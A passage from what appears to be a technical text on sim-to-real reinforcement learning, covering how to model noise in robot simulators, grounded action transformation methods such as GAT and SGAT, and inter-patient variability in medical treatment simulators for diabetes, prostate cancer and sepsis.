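The learned model also has a different mean response, so its lead over the noise-free simulator isn't due to noise alone. The two simple models differ only in noise, and adding noise accounts for most of the improvement. However, Sheckells and colleagues chose the hand-tuned noise level by testing the resulting policies on the real car, which an engineer often can't do. The learned model was clearly better at predicting the performance of the policy trained in it. It was also the only model for which the bounds on cost and collision probability calculated in simulation held on the real car.

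The model assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next, and an engineer can check both assumptions on the residuals. If 400 residuals are independent, the correlation between consecutive residuals will be within about 0.1 of zero 95% of the time. A larger positive correlation suggests gusts or a variable missing from the state. If the residuals of each episode cluster around a different average, a parameter such as the load probably varies between episodes.

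Errors can also be correlated across sensors. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that responses within some groups of robot sensors are highly correlated, although simulators had traditionally treated them as independent. Controllers evolved with a mixture of shared and independent sensor noise transferred better to the real robot.

The tails of the distribution matter most near a cliff. Suppose a robot slips one square sideways on 1% of its steps and otherwise moves exactly as planned. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.1 squares. A bell curve of the same width produces a push of more than half a square less than once in a million steps, but the real robot slips once in a hundred. The simulator has the right variance, yet its robot practically never falls. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared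 variance, reveals the difference. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 98 for these residuals.

Some of the residual may be sensor error. Let x be the robot's true position, u the intended movement, w the noise in the motion and v the error of the position sensor. The robot moves to x + u + w, but the log contains only measured positions, so the residual of step t is

r_t = w_t + v_{t+1} − v_t

If all the errors are independent, the variance of r is σ_w² + 2σ_v². The covariance between neighbouring residuals is −σ_v², because the same sensor error enters one residual with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Suppose the variance is 9 square millimetres and the covariance is −4. The sensor error then has a variance of 4, and the motion has a variance of 9 − 8 = 1. An engineer who treated the whole residual as motion would give the simulated motion nine times the correct variance.

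Over k steps, the motion contributes kσ_w² while the sensor still contributes 2σ_v², so the motion accounts for a larger share of the variance when measurements are taken further apart. For this reason, *DROPO* (2022), a method for fitting simulators to recorded data, lets the user compare states several steps apart. The covariance calculation fails if gusts make the motion noise correlated. A separate measurement, for instance with cameras around the room, is then more reliable.

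A noise level also depends on the simulator's step length. A slip rate of 1% per 0.1 seconds is about 0.5% per 0.05 seconds. The simulator of Sheckells and colleagues draws a random velocity every 0.02 seconds and multiplies it by the step length. Halving the step without refitting the model would therefore halve the variance of the car's position after one second.

### Slips that never appear in the data

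None of these checks can find a slip that isn't in the recordings. If the robot slips with probability p at each step, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent steps without slipping. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation, known as the rule of three, for samples of more than 30.

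The engineer needs about 700 steps (3/0.0043) without a slip, or 70 complete crossings, to rule out the 0.43% fall rate at which the detour becomes better. If the robot slips once, the requirement rises to about 1,110 steps. A fall penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold, so the engineer would need about 7,500 steps without a slip.

A floor that is safe enough for the edge route will often fail this test. If the true slip rate is 0.2%, the edge is the better route, but three in four runs of 700 steps would contain at least one slip.

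After a clean run of any length, the most likely value of the slip probability p is zero, so a simulator fitted by maximum likelihood has no slips. Setting p to the upper limit, 3/n, errs in the other direction. After 100 clean steps, p would be 3%, and the robot would take the detour even if the floor were completely dry. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions a similar paradox in drug safety, where the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. It is more useful to treat zero to 3/n as a range and check whether the best route changes within it. If it does, the recordings are too short to settle the choice.

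Harmless slips are evidence too. If the robot is equally likely to slip towards the cliff and away from it, 350 steps without a slip are enough, because the total slip rate is then probably below 0.86% and the fall rate below half of that. But the engineer needs a log of every slip and a good reason to believe that slips in both directions are equally likely.

The 700 steps also have to be independent and typical of the conditions the robot will meet. A thousand steps recorded on one dry morning are weak evidence of how often the robot will slip on a wet afternoon. If each gust lasts five steps, 700 steps without a disturbance only limit the rate at which gusts start to 0.43% per step, so gusts could still push the robot on about 2% of steps on average.

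### Grounded action transformation

Once an engineer has a model of the real response, it still has to get into the simulator, and many simulators don't let users change their internal physics. Grounded action transformation (GAT) avoids this problem by changing the actions on their way into the simulator. Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, describe it as two learned functions:

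- A forward model, f(s, a), learned from real recordings, predicts the next real state.
- An inverse model, f_sim⁻¹(s, s'), learned from simulated runs, gives the action that takes the simulator from s to s'.

When the agent chooses action a, the simulator instead executes g(s, a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s, a)). Suppose a command of 10 degrees moves a real arm by only 5, while the simulated arm moves the full 10. The forward model f predicts a movement of 5 degrees, and the inverse model f_sim⁻¹ converts this to a command of 5, which moves the simulated arm by 5. The agent then trains in the corrected simulator, and the process can be repeated with new recordings of the resulting policy.

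On flat ground, GAT raised the walking speed of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, from 19.5 to 28.0 centimetres per second in two rounds, starting from a hand-coded gait already among the fastest available. Hanna and colleagues also ran ten trials per method using Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. Training in the uncorrected simulator failed to find a stable, improved walk in seven of the ten trials. Adding Gaussian noise to the actions reduced the failures to five, and GAT reduced them to one. The uncorrected simulator's main fault in this test was a wrong average response, and adding noise helped less than correcting it.

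The forward model in GAT gives one prediction for each state and action, so it removes the noise. Take the square above the cliff and the action "right", with a 1% chance of a push over the edge. The most likely next state is the square to the right. The inverse model translates this back into "right", and the corrected simulator is as dry as the original. (With continuous states and squared error, the forward model predicts the mean instead, as in the example of the ball and the post.)

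*Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single predicted next state with a probability distribution. At each step, the method, SGAT, draws a next state from the distribution and passes it to the inverse model. One time in a hundred, the drawn state is a fall, so the inverse model outputs "down" and the simulated robot steps off the cliff. The simulator is still deterministic but now receives random actions. For continuous states, the forward network predicts a bell curve for each component of the state.

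Desai and colleagues first tested GAT and SGAT on a grid with a cliff. The agent received 100 for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a fall and 0.1 for each step. In the "real" version, a random direction replaced the agent's choice at a rate that they varied from 0 to 1. They averaged 10,000 episodes for each policy. GAT always took the shortest path, and SGAT scored higher at every noise level between the two extremes. However, the rewards made it easy for SGAT to win. If ten squares border the cliff, walking one row further back adds two steps and loses 0.2, while a fall loses about 110 compared with reaching the goal. The safer row is better once the replacement rate exceeds roughly 0.07%.

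They next tested the methods on two standard simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each method. In the pole-balancing task, both GAT and SGAT handled Gaussian noise in the actions as long as the pole had the right mass. Balancing a nearly upright pole is close to the linear-quadratic problems in which additive noise doesn't change the best control. When the "real" pole was also ten times heavier, SGAT did much better than GAT at high noise levels. SGAT also did better in a noisy running task, with and without a 43% error in the runner's mass. Adding action noise by hand worked only when the amount happened to suit the target, and it did badly when the target had little noise.

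For the real-world test, they put foam packing under the turf of a robot football pitch so that the force on the NAO's foot varied from step to step. With its original gait, the robot averaged 14.7 centimetres per second on this surface and always fell. After each round, they tested one policy from each method over ten walks.

| Method | Speed after round 1 (cm/s) | Falls | Speed after round 2 (cm/s) | Falls |
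|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 15.7 ± 3.0 | 6 of 10 | 18.5 ± 3.6 | 10 of 10 |
| SGAT | 16.9 ± 0.7 | 0 of 10 | 18.0 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The GAT policy leaned forward to walk faster, and its second round made it faster and less stable. The SGAT policy took shorter steps and stayed upright. Such a large difference in falls would be very unlikely if the policies were equally stable. But each method produced only one policy per round, so the results don't show how much the policies would vary between training runs. Zero falls in ten walks is also compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26%.

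On the foam, Desai and colleagues compared SGAT only with GAT and the original gait, not with hand-added noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some noise in training helped, but not that SGAT had learned the right amount. SGAT's forward model treats sensor error and its own prediction errors as noise in the motion, and this extra randomness may also have helped.

SGAT draws new noise at every step, so it can't produce a gust that lasts several steps. Desai and colleagues suggest a mixture of bell curves for cases with separate outcomes, like the ball and the post. SGAT can reproduce a state only if some simulator action leads to it, so it can't model a shove stronger than the simulated motors can deliver. It also assumes a deterministic simulator. If the simulator has noise of its own, the inverse model has to find a distribution of actions, which is harder.

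### Later methods for fitting noise

Several later methods improve the correction without modelling its randomness. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) observes that errors in the forward and inverse models compound, and trains a single network to transform the actions instead. *ASAP* (2025) learns a correction Δa for humanoid robots, so that the simulator executes a + Δa. The correction is a function of the current state and action, so it suits a consistently weak motor better than a floor that is sometimes slippery.

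*DROPO* fits a distribution over the simulator's parameters. It resets the simulator to a recorded state, tries many parameter values, and adjusts the distribution to make the recorded next states as likely as possible. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood methods of this kind converge to the true parameters as data accumulate, provided that different parameter values produce distinguishable data and some technical conditions hold. The guarantee doesn't help if the simulator has no parameter for slipping.

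Such a fit can also be wrong about how often the noise changes. If the real noise changes independently at every step, a simulator with a range of friction values can still match the variation in single steps. But if it keeps each value for a whole episode, as with the two kinds of patient, the simulated spread after 100 steps is ten times too large.

Other methods fit the transition noise itself. *Residual Dynamics Learning for Trajectory Tracking for Multi-rotor Aerial Vehicles* (2023) models a drone's residual dynamics with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve fit, plus white noise. *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data* (2023) trains one network for a system's average motion and another for the size of its random part, and both can vary with the state. A model trained on three minutes of manual flight was enough to control a six-rotor drone at nearly double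 the speeds and tilt angles in the recording. That is impressive for the average motion, but such a short recording will probably miss rare disturbances, since a gust that comes once an hour has only a 5% chance of starting within three minutes.

In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) infer disturbances from their effects. A legged robot often can't sense a contact before it happens, so a model that predicts from past observations averages the outcomes with and without contact. Yao and colleagues instead start from a simulated step whose outcome is known, extract a compact code for whatever caused that outcome, translate the code to match real data, and calculate what the same event would have done to the real robot. The policy then trains on the translated steps.

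They tested this on a Go2, a four-legged robot, with a ball rolling in a box on its back. In simulation with a 5-kilogram ball, the method's one-step prediction error was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a recurrent network that used past observations. They then collected 20 minutes of data from the real robot and retrained its policy. The error in following turning commands fell from 0.248 to 0.179 radians per second, while retraining with randomised parameters and sensor noise raised it to 0.331. These are single figures with no measure of variation. The new policy was also no steadier than the original and used about 5% more power.

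The translation corrects how a rolling ball or a missed foothold affects the robot, but the events still come from the simulator. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover an effect that is entirely absent from the simulator.

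## Modelling differences between patients

A simulator of medical treatment has to represent differences between patients as well as randomness within each one. A policy trained on a single virtual patient learns only how that patient responds. Unlike a momentary fluctuation, a patient's unusual sensitivity to a drug tends to last, so a policy that tracks past responses can detect it and adjust.

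### Drawing a virtual patient

Builders of medical simulators usually start from a mechanistic model, a set of equations for how the body absorbs, uses and clears a substance. The equations are the same for everyone, but their parameters differ. For patient i, the standard construction draws each parameter as

θ_i = θ_pop · exp(η_i)

where θ_pop is the typical value and η_i is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation ω. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model, because it combines a fixed effect that everyone shares (θ_pop) with a random effect for each patient (η_i). The exponential keeps the parameter positive and makes the variation proportional to its size.

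Suppose θ is insulin sensitivity, defined here as the drop in blood glucose that one unit of insulin causes. Its typical value is 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). If ω is 0.4, about two-thirds of patients have a sensitivity between 27 and 60 mg/dl. The mean is 43 mg/dl, which is above the typical value because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side.

The η values of different parameters are often correlated. For example, a gram of sugar and a unit of insulin both tend to change blood glucose more in a smaller body. Suppose a meal raises the typical patient's glucose by 240 mg/dl and six units of insulin lower it by the same amount. If the rise and the drop vary independently, each with ω = 0.3, the net change has a standard deviation of 109 mg/dl across patients. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 50 mg/dl. Independent draws would therefore produce too many patients who react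 strongly to sugar but barely to insulin, and a policy trained on them might be too cautious. If the two effects added up instead of cancelling, independent draws would make the virtual patients too similar.

These differences between people are inter-patient variability. One person's response also changes over time (intra-patient variability), which the model can represent with a further term:

θ_ik = θ_pop · exp(η_i + κ_ik)

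Here κ_ik takes a new value each day k or follows a daily rhythm. The sensor adds measurement error on top of this variation in the body.

Separating η from κ requires repeated measurements of the same people. If ω is 0.4 and κ has a standard deviation of 0.2, single responses from many patients have a combined standard deviation of about 0.45 on the logarithmic scale, and any split of this variation between the two terms fits the responses equally well. The split matters greatly to a policy because past responses help predict a patient's next one only if the differences between patients are lasting.

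### A dose for the average patient

A patient's glucose is 240 mg/dl and the target is 120. The usual safe range is 70 to 180. High glucose does damage over years, while low glucose can cause seizures or a coma much sooner. For the typical patient, three units of insulin bring glucose exactly to the target (240 − 3 × 40 = 120). For a patient whose η is one standard deviation above average, the same dose lowers glucose to 61, which is dangerously low.

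Comparing doses requires a reward. The table uses a simplified version of the one in Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives 0.5 for a reading in the safe range, −0.8 for one that is too high and −1.5 for one that is too low. (The original has harsher penalties for extreme values.)

| Dose (units) | Typical patient's glucose | Patients above 180 | Patients in range | Patients below 70 | Average reward |
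|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 24% | 73% | 3% | 0.13 |
| 2.4 | 144 | 12% | 80% | 8% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 120 | 4% | 77% | 19% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 80 | 1% | 55% | 44% | −0.39 |

In a simulator that contains only the typical patient, every dose between 1.5 and 4.25 units earns the full reward of 0.5. Training could end at 4 units as easily as at 3, and 4 units would take 44% of real patients below the safe range. The best single dose for the whole population is about 2.4 units, which is less than the typical patient needs. It is lower mostly because a larger dose widens the spread of outcomes, as harder braking did with the worn brake, and partly because low readings are penalised more than high ones.

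Knowing the patient's own sensitivity would remove most of the risk, but not all of it, because the response still varies from day to day. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for κ, a dose chosen to bring that patient to exactly 120 would take them below 70 about 4% of the time.

### Why the best policy depends on past responses

A doctor who doesn't know a patient's sensitivity to insulin can give one unit first and see how far the patient's glucose falls. Suppose two patients both have a glucose level of 180 after that unit. One started at 240, so the unit lowered it by 60, and one more unit should bring it to 120. The other started at 220, so the unit lowered it by 40, and this patient should need 1.5 more units to reach 120. A policy that looks only at the current reading has to give both the same dose.

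Since the response also varies from day to day, a single large drop may be partly chance. The best estimate of η shrinks the observed deviation towards zero by a factor of

ω² / (ω² + σ²/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of κ and n is the number of responses so far. With the values above, the factor is 0.8 after one response, so a drop of 60 implies a sensitivity of about 55. After four responses that average 60, it implies about 59. (The average here is taken on the logarithmic scale, and the formula ignores measurement error.) Testing has a price as well, because a cautious first dose leaves the patient's glucose high for longer.

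A contextual MDP formally models differences between patients. Each episode has a context, drawn at the start, that determines the transition kernel. In medicine the context is the patient. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, explain that when the context is hidden, the best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions. This holds even if each patient's kernel is deterministic. Designers often use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

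Some agents have no such memory. Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022), in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, treat insulin dosing as a problem with a partly hidden state, in which a sensor reading soon after an injection does not yet reflect its effect. Their agent acts only every 30 to 60 minutes and uses only the latest reading. They report good results, and the longer interval helps with the delay. But an agent that sees only the latest reading can't infer how sensitive a patient is to insulin, so any adjustment to the patient has to come from training. Some earlier agents used the past four or 24 hours of readings and doses.

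### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

Most research of this kind on type 1 diabetes uses a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for preclinical testing of automatic insulin systems. The simulator combines differential equations for glucose and insulin with models of the glucose sensor and the insulin pump.

Version 3.2 contains 33 virtual patients: 11 adults, 11 adolescents and 11 children. They differ from one another, but their insulin sensitivity doesn't follow a daily rhythm, according to Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues (2022) in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*. The researchers acknowledge that this can limit what simulations of several meals show, but they kept the assumption to avoid altering an FDA-approved model. Although their reason is understandable,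 it means that regulatory approval can help preserve a gap in a simulator.

The 2017 version lets each patient's insulin sensitivity change over the day and adds the "dawn phenomenon", a rise in glucose in the early morning. In their review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) list 300 virtual patients for this version. They write that its remaining limitations include rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein in meals.

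Many reinforcement-learning researchers, including Viroonluecha and colleagues, use an open-source Python version. It reimplements the 2008 simulator with 30 patients, ten from each age group, so it lacks both of the 2017 additions. Its meals can be random and its sensors are noisy, but the simulated body always responds the same way to the same meals and doses.

Thirty patients are also a small sample. An agent trained on ten virtual adults can adapt to the peculiarities of those ten. This is the simulation optimisation bias, with patients in place of random runs. Giving every patient the same amount of food can also distort the simulation, since a portion that suits a large adult is too much for a small one. Olçomendy and colleagues therefore scale each meal to the patient's body weight.

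Some researchers add variation themselves, as Zhu and colleagues did for their insulin adviser. The adviser uses recent glucose readings, the carbohydrate in the meal, the time and the insulin still active from earlier doses to scale the terms of a standard dose formula by factors between 0.2 and 2. It learned first on the simulator's average patients and then spent 180 simulated days adapting to each of ten adults and ten adolescents. Throughout testing, meal times and sizes varied, patients misjudged the carbohydrate in their meals, and insulin sensitivity rose and fell by 30% along a sine wave.

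Over 90 further simulated days, the adults spent 80.9% of the time in the safe range and 1.9% below it, compared with 74.1% and 5.5% under the standard formula. The adolescents' time in range rose from 54.9% to 61.6%. These improvements are substantial, but they don't measure the effect of the added variation, because Zhu and colleagues report no run without it. The standard formula also kept fixed settings while the agent adapted to each patient, so some of the benefit may come from personalisation that a simpler method could match. And if the sine wave repeats identically every day, an agent that knows the time can learn to predict it, so the wave doesn't act as noise for that agent.

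### Prostate cancer and the hidden tumour

Xie and colleagues measured how variation absent from training affects a policy. They studied adaptive therapy for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment kills drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug when the tumour has shrunk, so that sensitive cells grow back and suppress the resistant ones.

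A pilot trial with 17 patients used a simple rule called AT50. Doctors paused the drug abiraterone when a blood marker, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), fell below half its original level, and resumed the drug when PSA returned to its original level. The median time until the disease progressed was more than twice as long as in a comparison group on continuous treatment.

The simulator follows the number of sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R:

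- dS/dt = r_S · S · (1 − (S + R) / (C(1 − λu)))
- dR/dt = r_R · R · (1 − (αS + R) / C)

C is the number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support, and u is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause. With λ = 0.95, treatment cuts the capacity for sensitive cells by 95%. The parameter α measures how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones, which stop growing once αS + R reaches C. At the fitted value of α = 6, sensitive cells can stop resistant growth by filling about a sixth of the capacity, but if α is 2, they have to fill about half. The benefit of pausing treatment therefore depends heavily on α, which was fitted to the PSA records of only 32 patients.

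In the nominal simulator, all patients share the same α and growth rates and differ only in their initial numbers of cells. To create a virtual patient, Xie and colleagues pick one of the 32 and multiply each of its two initial cell numbers by a separate factor exp(η), with ω = 0.2 and no correlation. The simulation is deterministic from then on. The policy's only input is PSA relative to its starting level. PSA reflects the total S + R, so two patients with the same reading may have very different proportions of resistant cells. A recurrent network has to infer this difference from how PSA responded to earlier treatments and pauses.

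The policy decides once a month, for up to 65 months, whether to treat. It must treat at the first visit and whenever the measured PSA is at or above its original level. Progression means that the tumour is at least 20% larger than at the start, and the reward is the number of months before progression. Xie and colleagues count a policy as harming a patient if progression comes more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment. Only a simulator allows this comparison, because no real patient can receive both treatments from the same starting point.

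The table gives the average progression-free months for 1,000 virtual patients, with the proportion harmed in brackets where the paper reports it. The robust policy is one of three versions.

| Test condition | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Nominal policy | Policy trained with PSA errors | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 15.81 | 29.58 (28.4%) | 50.35 (0.2%) | 45.94 (0.1%) | 48.77 (0.0%) |
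| Errors in PSA | 15.81 | 16.46 (43.8%) | 32.96 (14.4%) | 44.49 (2.0%) | 38.65 |
| Dynamics vary at random each month | 16.11 | 19.04 (44.4%) | 45.74 (8.9%) | 47.15 | 53.31 (1.0%) |
| Adversary chooses the dynamics in 25% of months | 15.68 | 17.92 (45.9%) | 39.12 (12.2%) | 40.91 | 46.57 (1.3%) |
| Adversary chooses every month | 12.72 | 11.65 (65.1%) | 17.46 (29.1%) | 18.80 | 23.26 (0.6%) |

The nominal policy is far better than AT50 in the simulator it trained in. It uses about the same amount of drug, treating in 30.3% of months compared with AT50's 28.7%, but alternates between treatment and pauses about twice as often.

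This ranking depends on the definition of progression. If growth during a pause doesn't count, a rule that withholds the drug whenever allowed averages 53.79 months, the same as the learned policies, and AT50 reaches 52.60. Xie and colleagues reject that definition because it never penalizes growth during a pause. Their choice seems reasonable, but it also gives the learned policy its large lead.

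### Errors in the blood marker

The PSA errors are observation noise, so the tumour itself behaves as before. Each month, the logarithm of the reading shifts by a random amount of up to 0.2 in either direction, which changes the reading by up to roughly 20%. The nominal policy loses 17 months on average and harms 14.4% of patients instead of 0.2%. One reason is that a reading can now be below the original level when the tumour has grown by 20%, so the rule that forces treatment to resume may take effect too late.

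A policy trained with these errors does almost as well when they occur (44.49 months) as when they don't (45.94 months). Training with errors lowers its result by 4.4 months in the nominal simulator, where the readings are perfect and the extra caution is unnecessary.

Errors of this size, which Xie and colleagues call realistic, are probably too large if measurement and ordinary day-to-day variation are the only sources. They cite a published threshold of about 19% for PSA, below which a doctor can't distinguish a change between two readings from such variation. By the usual convention, 95% of the differences that arise without any real change are below this threshold. With the simulated errors, the threshold would be about 36%. PSA is also an imperfect guide to tumour size, which could justify a larger error, though probably not one that is independent from month to month.

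The AT50 result is another reason to think the simulation may exaggerate how much harm measurement errors do. With these errors, AT50 is barely better than continuous treatment in the simulator. In the real trial, doctors used ordinary PSA tests, which also have errors, and the time to progression still more than doubled. The trial was small and not randomised, and it measured progression differently, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

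### Changes in the disease itself

To vary the dynamics, Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of multipliers for α and the growth rate. The values of α range from about 2 to 18. In the mildest test, the simulator picks one pair at random each month. The nominal policy's result falls from 50.35 to 45.74 months, which looks like a modest loss.

But on average the varied tumours are easier to control. The multipliers for α average more than one, so resistant cells face stronger competition than in the nominal simulator. Continuous treatment improves slightly, and the three robust policies improve from 48.13–48.77 months to 53.07–53.45 months. The nominal policy's reality gap is 4.6 months, which is less than the 7.7 months by which the policy trails the best one tested. In the cliff example, the gap was larger than the loss from ignoring noise.

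The robust policies trained against an adversary, a second network that chose among the 32 pairs of multipliers to make the treatment fail. The adversary chose the pair in 10%, 25% or 50% of the months, depending on the version, and a random draw decided the rest. In the nominal simulator, the robust policies did worse than the nominal one by 1.58 to 2.22 months. But they did better whenever the dynamics varied, including with 32 pairs they hadn't trained on, and they harmed at most 1.7% of the virtual patients in any of these tests.

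It is unclear how much of this is due to the adversary, because Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy on random monthly variation alone. The version with the weakest adversary, in which 90% of the months were random, did best when the test had little or no adversary. This suggests that ordinary random variation in training might provide much of the benefit. A stronger adversary in training helped mainly when the test adversary was also strong.

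When α changes at random every month, a bad month is usually followed by a better one. This differs from the most obvious worry, a patient whose α stays at 2 throughout. A lasting difference does more damage, but a policy with a memory can detect it. The adversary that controls every month can keep choosing weak competition, which reduces even the robust policies to between 23 and 25 months. Xie and colleagues don't report a test on a population in which α differs between patients but stays constant for each one.

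They did train on such a population. For these runs, they varied α from 2 to 8 between patients and drew the initial tumours from broad ranges without reference to the clinical records. On the 32 patients fitted to those records, the resulting nominal policy reached 48.59 months, compared with 48.43 for the one trained on variations of the same 32. Training on a much wider range of patients therefore did not worsen the result here, perhaps because the network can distinguish between types of patient. However, all 32 test patients have an α of 6, so the result doesn't show that the policy would work for patients with other values.

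The robust policies from the broad population also protected these 32 patients less completely. With an adversary in control every month, they harmed between 8.4% and 16.7% of the patients, compared with 47.3% for the nominal policy and 79.3% for AT50.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain why the number of virtual patients matters. If outcomes change smoothly with the patient's parameters, there is an upper bound on how far a policy trained on N randomly drawn patients falls short of the best possible one, and this bound shrinks as N grows. With four hidden numbers per patient, the bound shrinks roughly as N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. The actual shortfall may be much smaller. Xie and colleagues could draw about a million patients during each training run, which isn't possible with a fixed list of 30.

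All of these tests were simulated, and none of the learned policies has been used to treat a real patient. The 32 "fitted patients" are sets of initial cell numbers estimated from real records. Even the adversary can change only α and the growth rate, so it can't introduce a mechanism of drug resistance that the equations leave out.

### Individual, cluster and population policies

If patients differ so much, each could in principle have a separate policy. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compare separate and shared policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *MedGym*. They built 770 simulators from intensive-care records, one per patient, each combining simple physiological equations with a neural network. They held out 70 patients for testing.

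Wang and colleagues trained the individual policy on the test patient's own simulator, the cluster policy on a model of ten similar patients, and the population policy on a model of 100. They then ran all three on the test patient's simulator for 96 hours and recorded the SOFA score, which measures organ failure (lower is better). The policies either acted at fixed intervals or selected the time of their next action.

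| Policy | Final SOFA, fixed intervals | Patients who did better than under the population policy | Final SOFA, chosen intervals | Patients who did better than under the population policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 5.63 | 91.4% | 5.87 | 81.4% |
| Cluster | 6.61 | 71.4% | 6.55 | 65.7% |
| Population | 7.34 | – | 7.28 | – |

The order is the same in both cases, but the individual policy isn't a realistic option. It was trained on an exact copy of the patient it was tested on, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an oracle. Its score is better read as an estimate of how much perfect knowledge of the patient would help. The cluster policy has a milder form of this advantage. Wang and colleagues clustered patients by comparing their fitted simulators before setting some aside for testing. Choosing a test patient's cluster therefore required a model fitted to that patient's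 records, and a doctor admitting a new patient has no such model.

The population policy, however, may be weaker than it needed to be. It trained on one network fitted to the pooled data of 100 patients, rather than on each patient in turn, and such a network tends to average their responses, as in the example of the ball and the post. The simulated noise doesn't restore the differences, because it is the same bell curve in every direction and its variance depends only on the elapsed time. The policy also chooses treatment from the current state alone, so it can't use a patient's earlier responses. Xie and colleagues' networks were population policies too, but they trained on many distinct patients and had a memory. A sepsis policy of that kind might narrow the individual policy's lead, but MedGym's results don't include one.

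Wang and colleagues also measured safety by recording how long each patient's blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, stayed below a danger threshold. With chosen intervals, the cluster policy kept lactate below the threshold 88.4% of the time and the population policy 89.4%, so the cluster policy had a better SOFA score but was no safer. Each policy comes from a single training run, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

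The results also differed when the policies learned from fixed records instead of live simulation. In a test with ten patients, a cautious form of Q-learning benefited only from individual data, with final SOFA scores of 5.82, 7.00 and 7.06 for the individual, cluster and population policies. DQN did as well with cluster data as with individual data. With a third algorithm, the cluster policy was worse than the population policy. Restricting the data to more similar patients usually leaves less of it, and algorithms apparently differ in how well they learn from less data.

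Olçomendy and colleagues describe earlier work on the virtual adults of the UVA/Padova simulator, in which a single controller designed to tolerate differences between patients performed about as well as controllers tuned to each person. It received a signal at mealtimes and added a standard dose of insulin. Otherwise it kept measuring glucose and correcting, so it didn't need to predict each patient's response accurately. The result comes from a small cohort without a daily rhythm, but it suggests that large differences between patients don't always call for separate policies.

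### Treatments that nobody carries out

A patient may also fail to respond because the treatment never happened. The doctor may reject the recommendation, the pharmacy may not fill the prescription, or the patient may not take the pills. For the policy, this is action noise, as when a robot's wheels spin but the robot stays put. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the probability that a recommended action takes place its execution intensity. They cite economic modelling that assumes 25% for programmes run through insurers and 50% for those within a medical practice.

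They tested the effect on synthetic patients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. One policy learned only from data with an execution intensity of 50% and did not receive the intensity as an input. The other learned from the same amount of data, split among intensities of 25%, 50% and 75%, and received the current intensity as part of the state.

| Execution intensity in the test | Blood pressure reduction, uninformed policy | Blood pressure reduction, informed policy | Reduction in HbA1c, uninformed policy | Reduction in HbA1c, informed policy |
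|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 mmHg | 13.9 mmHg | 0.85 points | 1.06 points |
| 90% | 11.8 mmHg | 14.3 mmHg | 0.87 points | 1.16 points |

(HbA1c is a measure of average blood glucose over recent months.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that the informed policy adapts when more of its recommendations take effect, while the uninformed one does not. The diabetes figures fit this conclusion, since the informed policy improved by 0.10 points and the uninformed one by 0.02. The blood pressure figures don't, because the informed policy improved by 0.4 mmHg and the uninformed one by 0.5.

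The informed policy also did better at 50% execution intensity, the only level at which the uninformed policy had trained, so a mismatch between training and testing can't explain its lead there. Unstable learning may partly explain it, because the uninformed policy's blood pressure results varied widely between its three training runs (standard deviation 2.7 mmHg). The experiment also changed two things at once, since the informed policy trained on more varied data and was given the execution intensity. A third policy, trained on the varied data but not given the intensity, would have separated the two effects.

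## Training with noise and what it costs

A designer who adds slips or different patients to a simulator still has to decide how cautious the policy should be. Training can maximise the average return, the return in the worst few runs, or the return under the worst plausible slip rate. Noise also makes learning harder. In several experiments, agents trained with noise did worse than agents trained without it, even when the test contained the same noise.

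### Averaging over noise

In the simplest method, the simulator adds a random slip or push after each action, and the agent maximises its expected return under the resulting transition probabilities. Standard learning algorithms work unchanged, because the noisy simulator is still an MDP. The method fails when the noise has the wrong rate, direction or timing. For example, a robot trained with p = 0.002 still takes the edge route.

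Domain randomisation draws the simulator's parameters, ξ, from a distribution D, usually once per episode. Training then maximises the average over the draws:

max over π of E[ J(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from D

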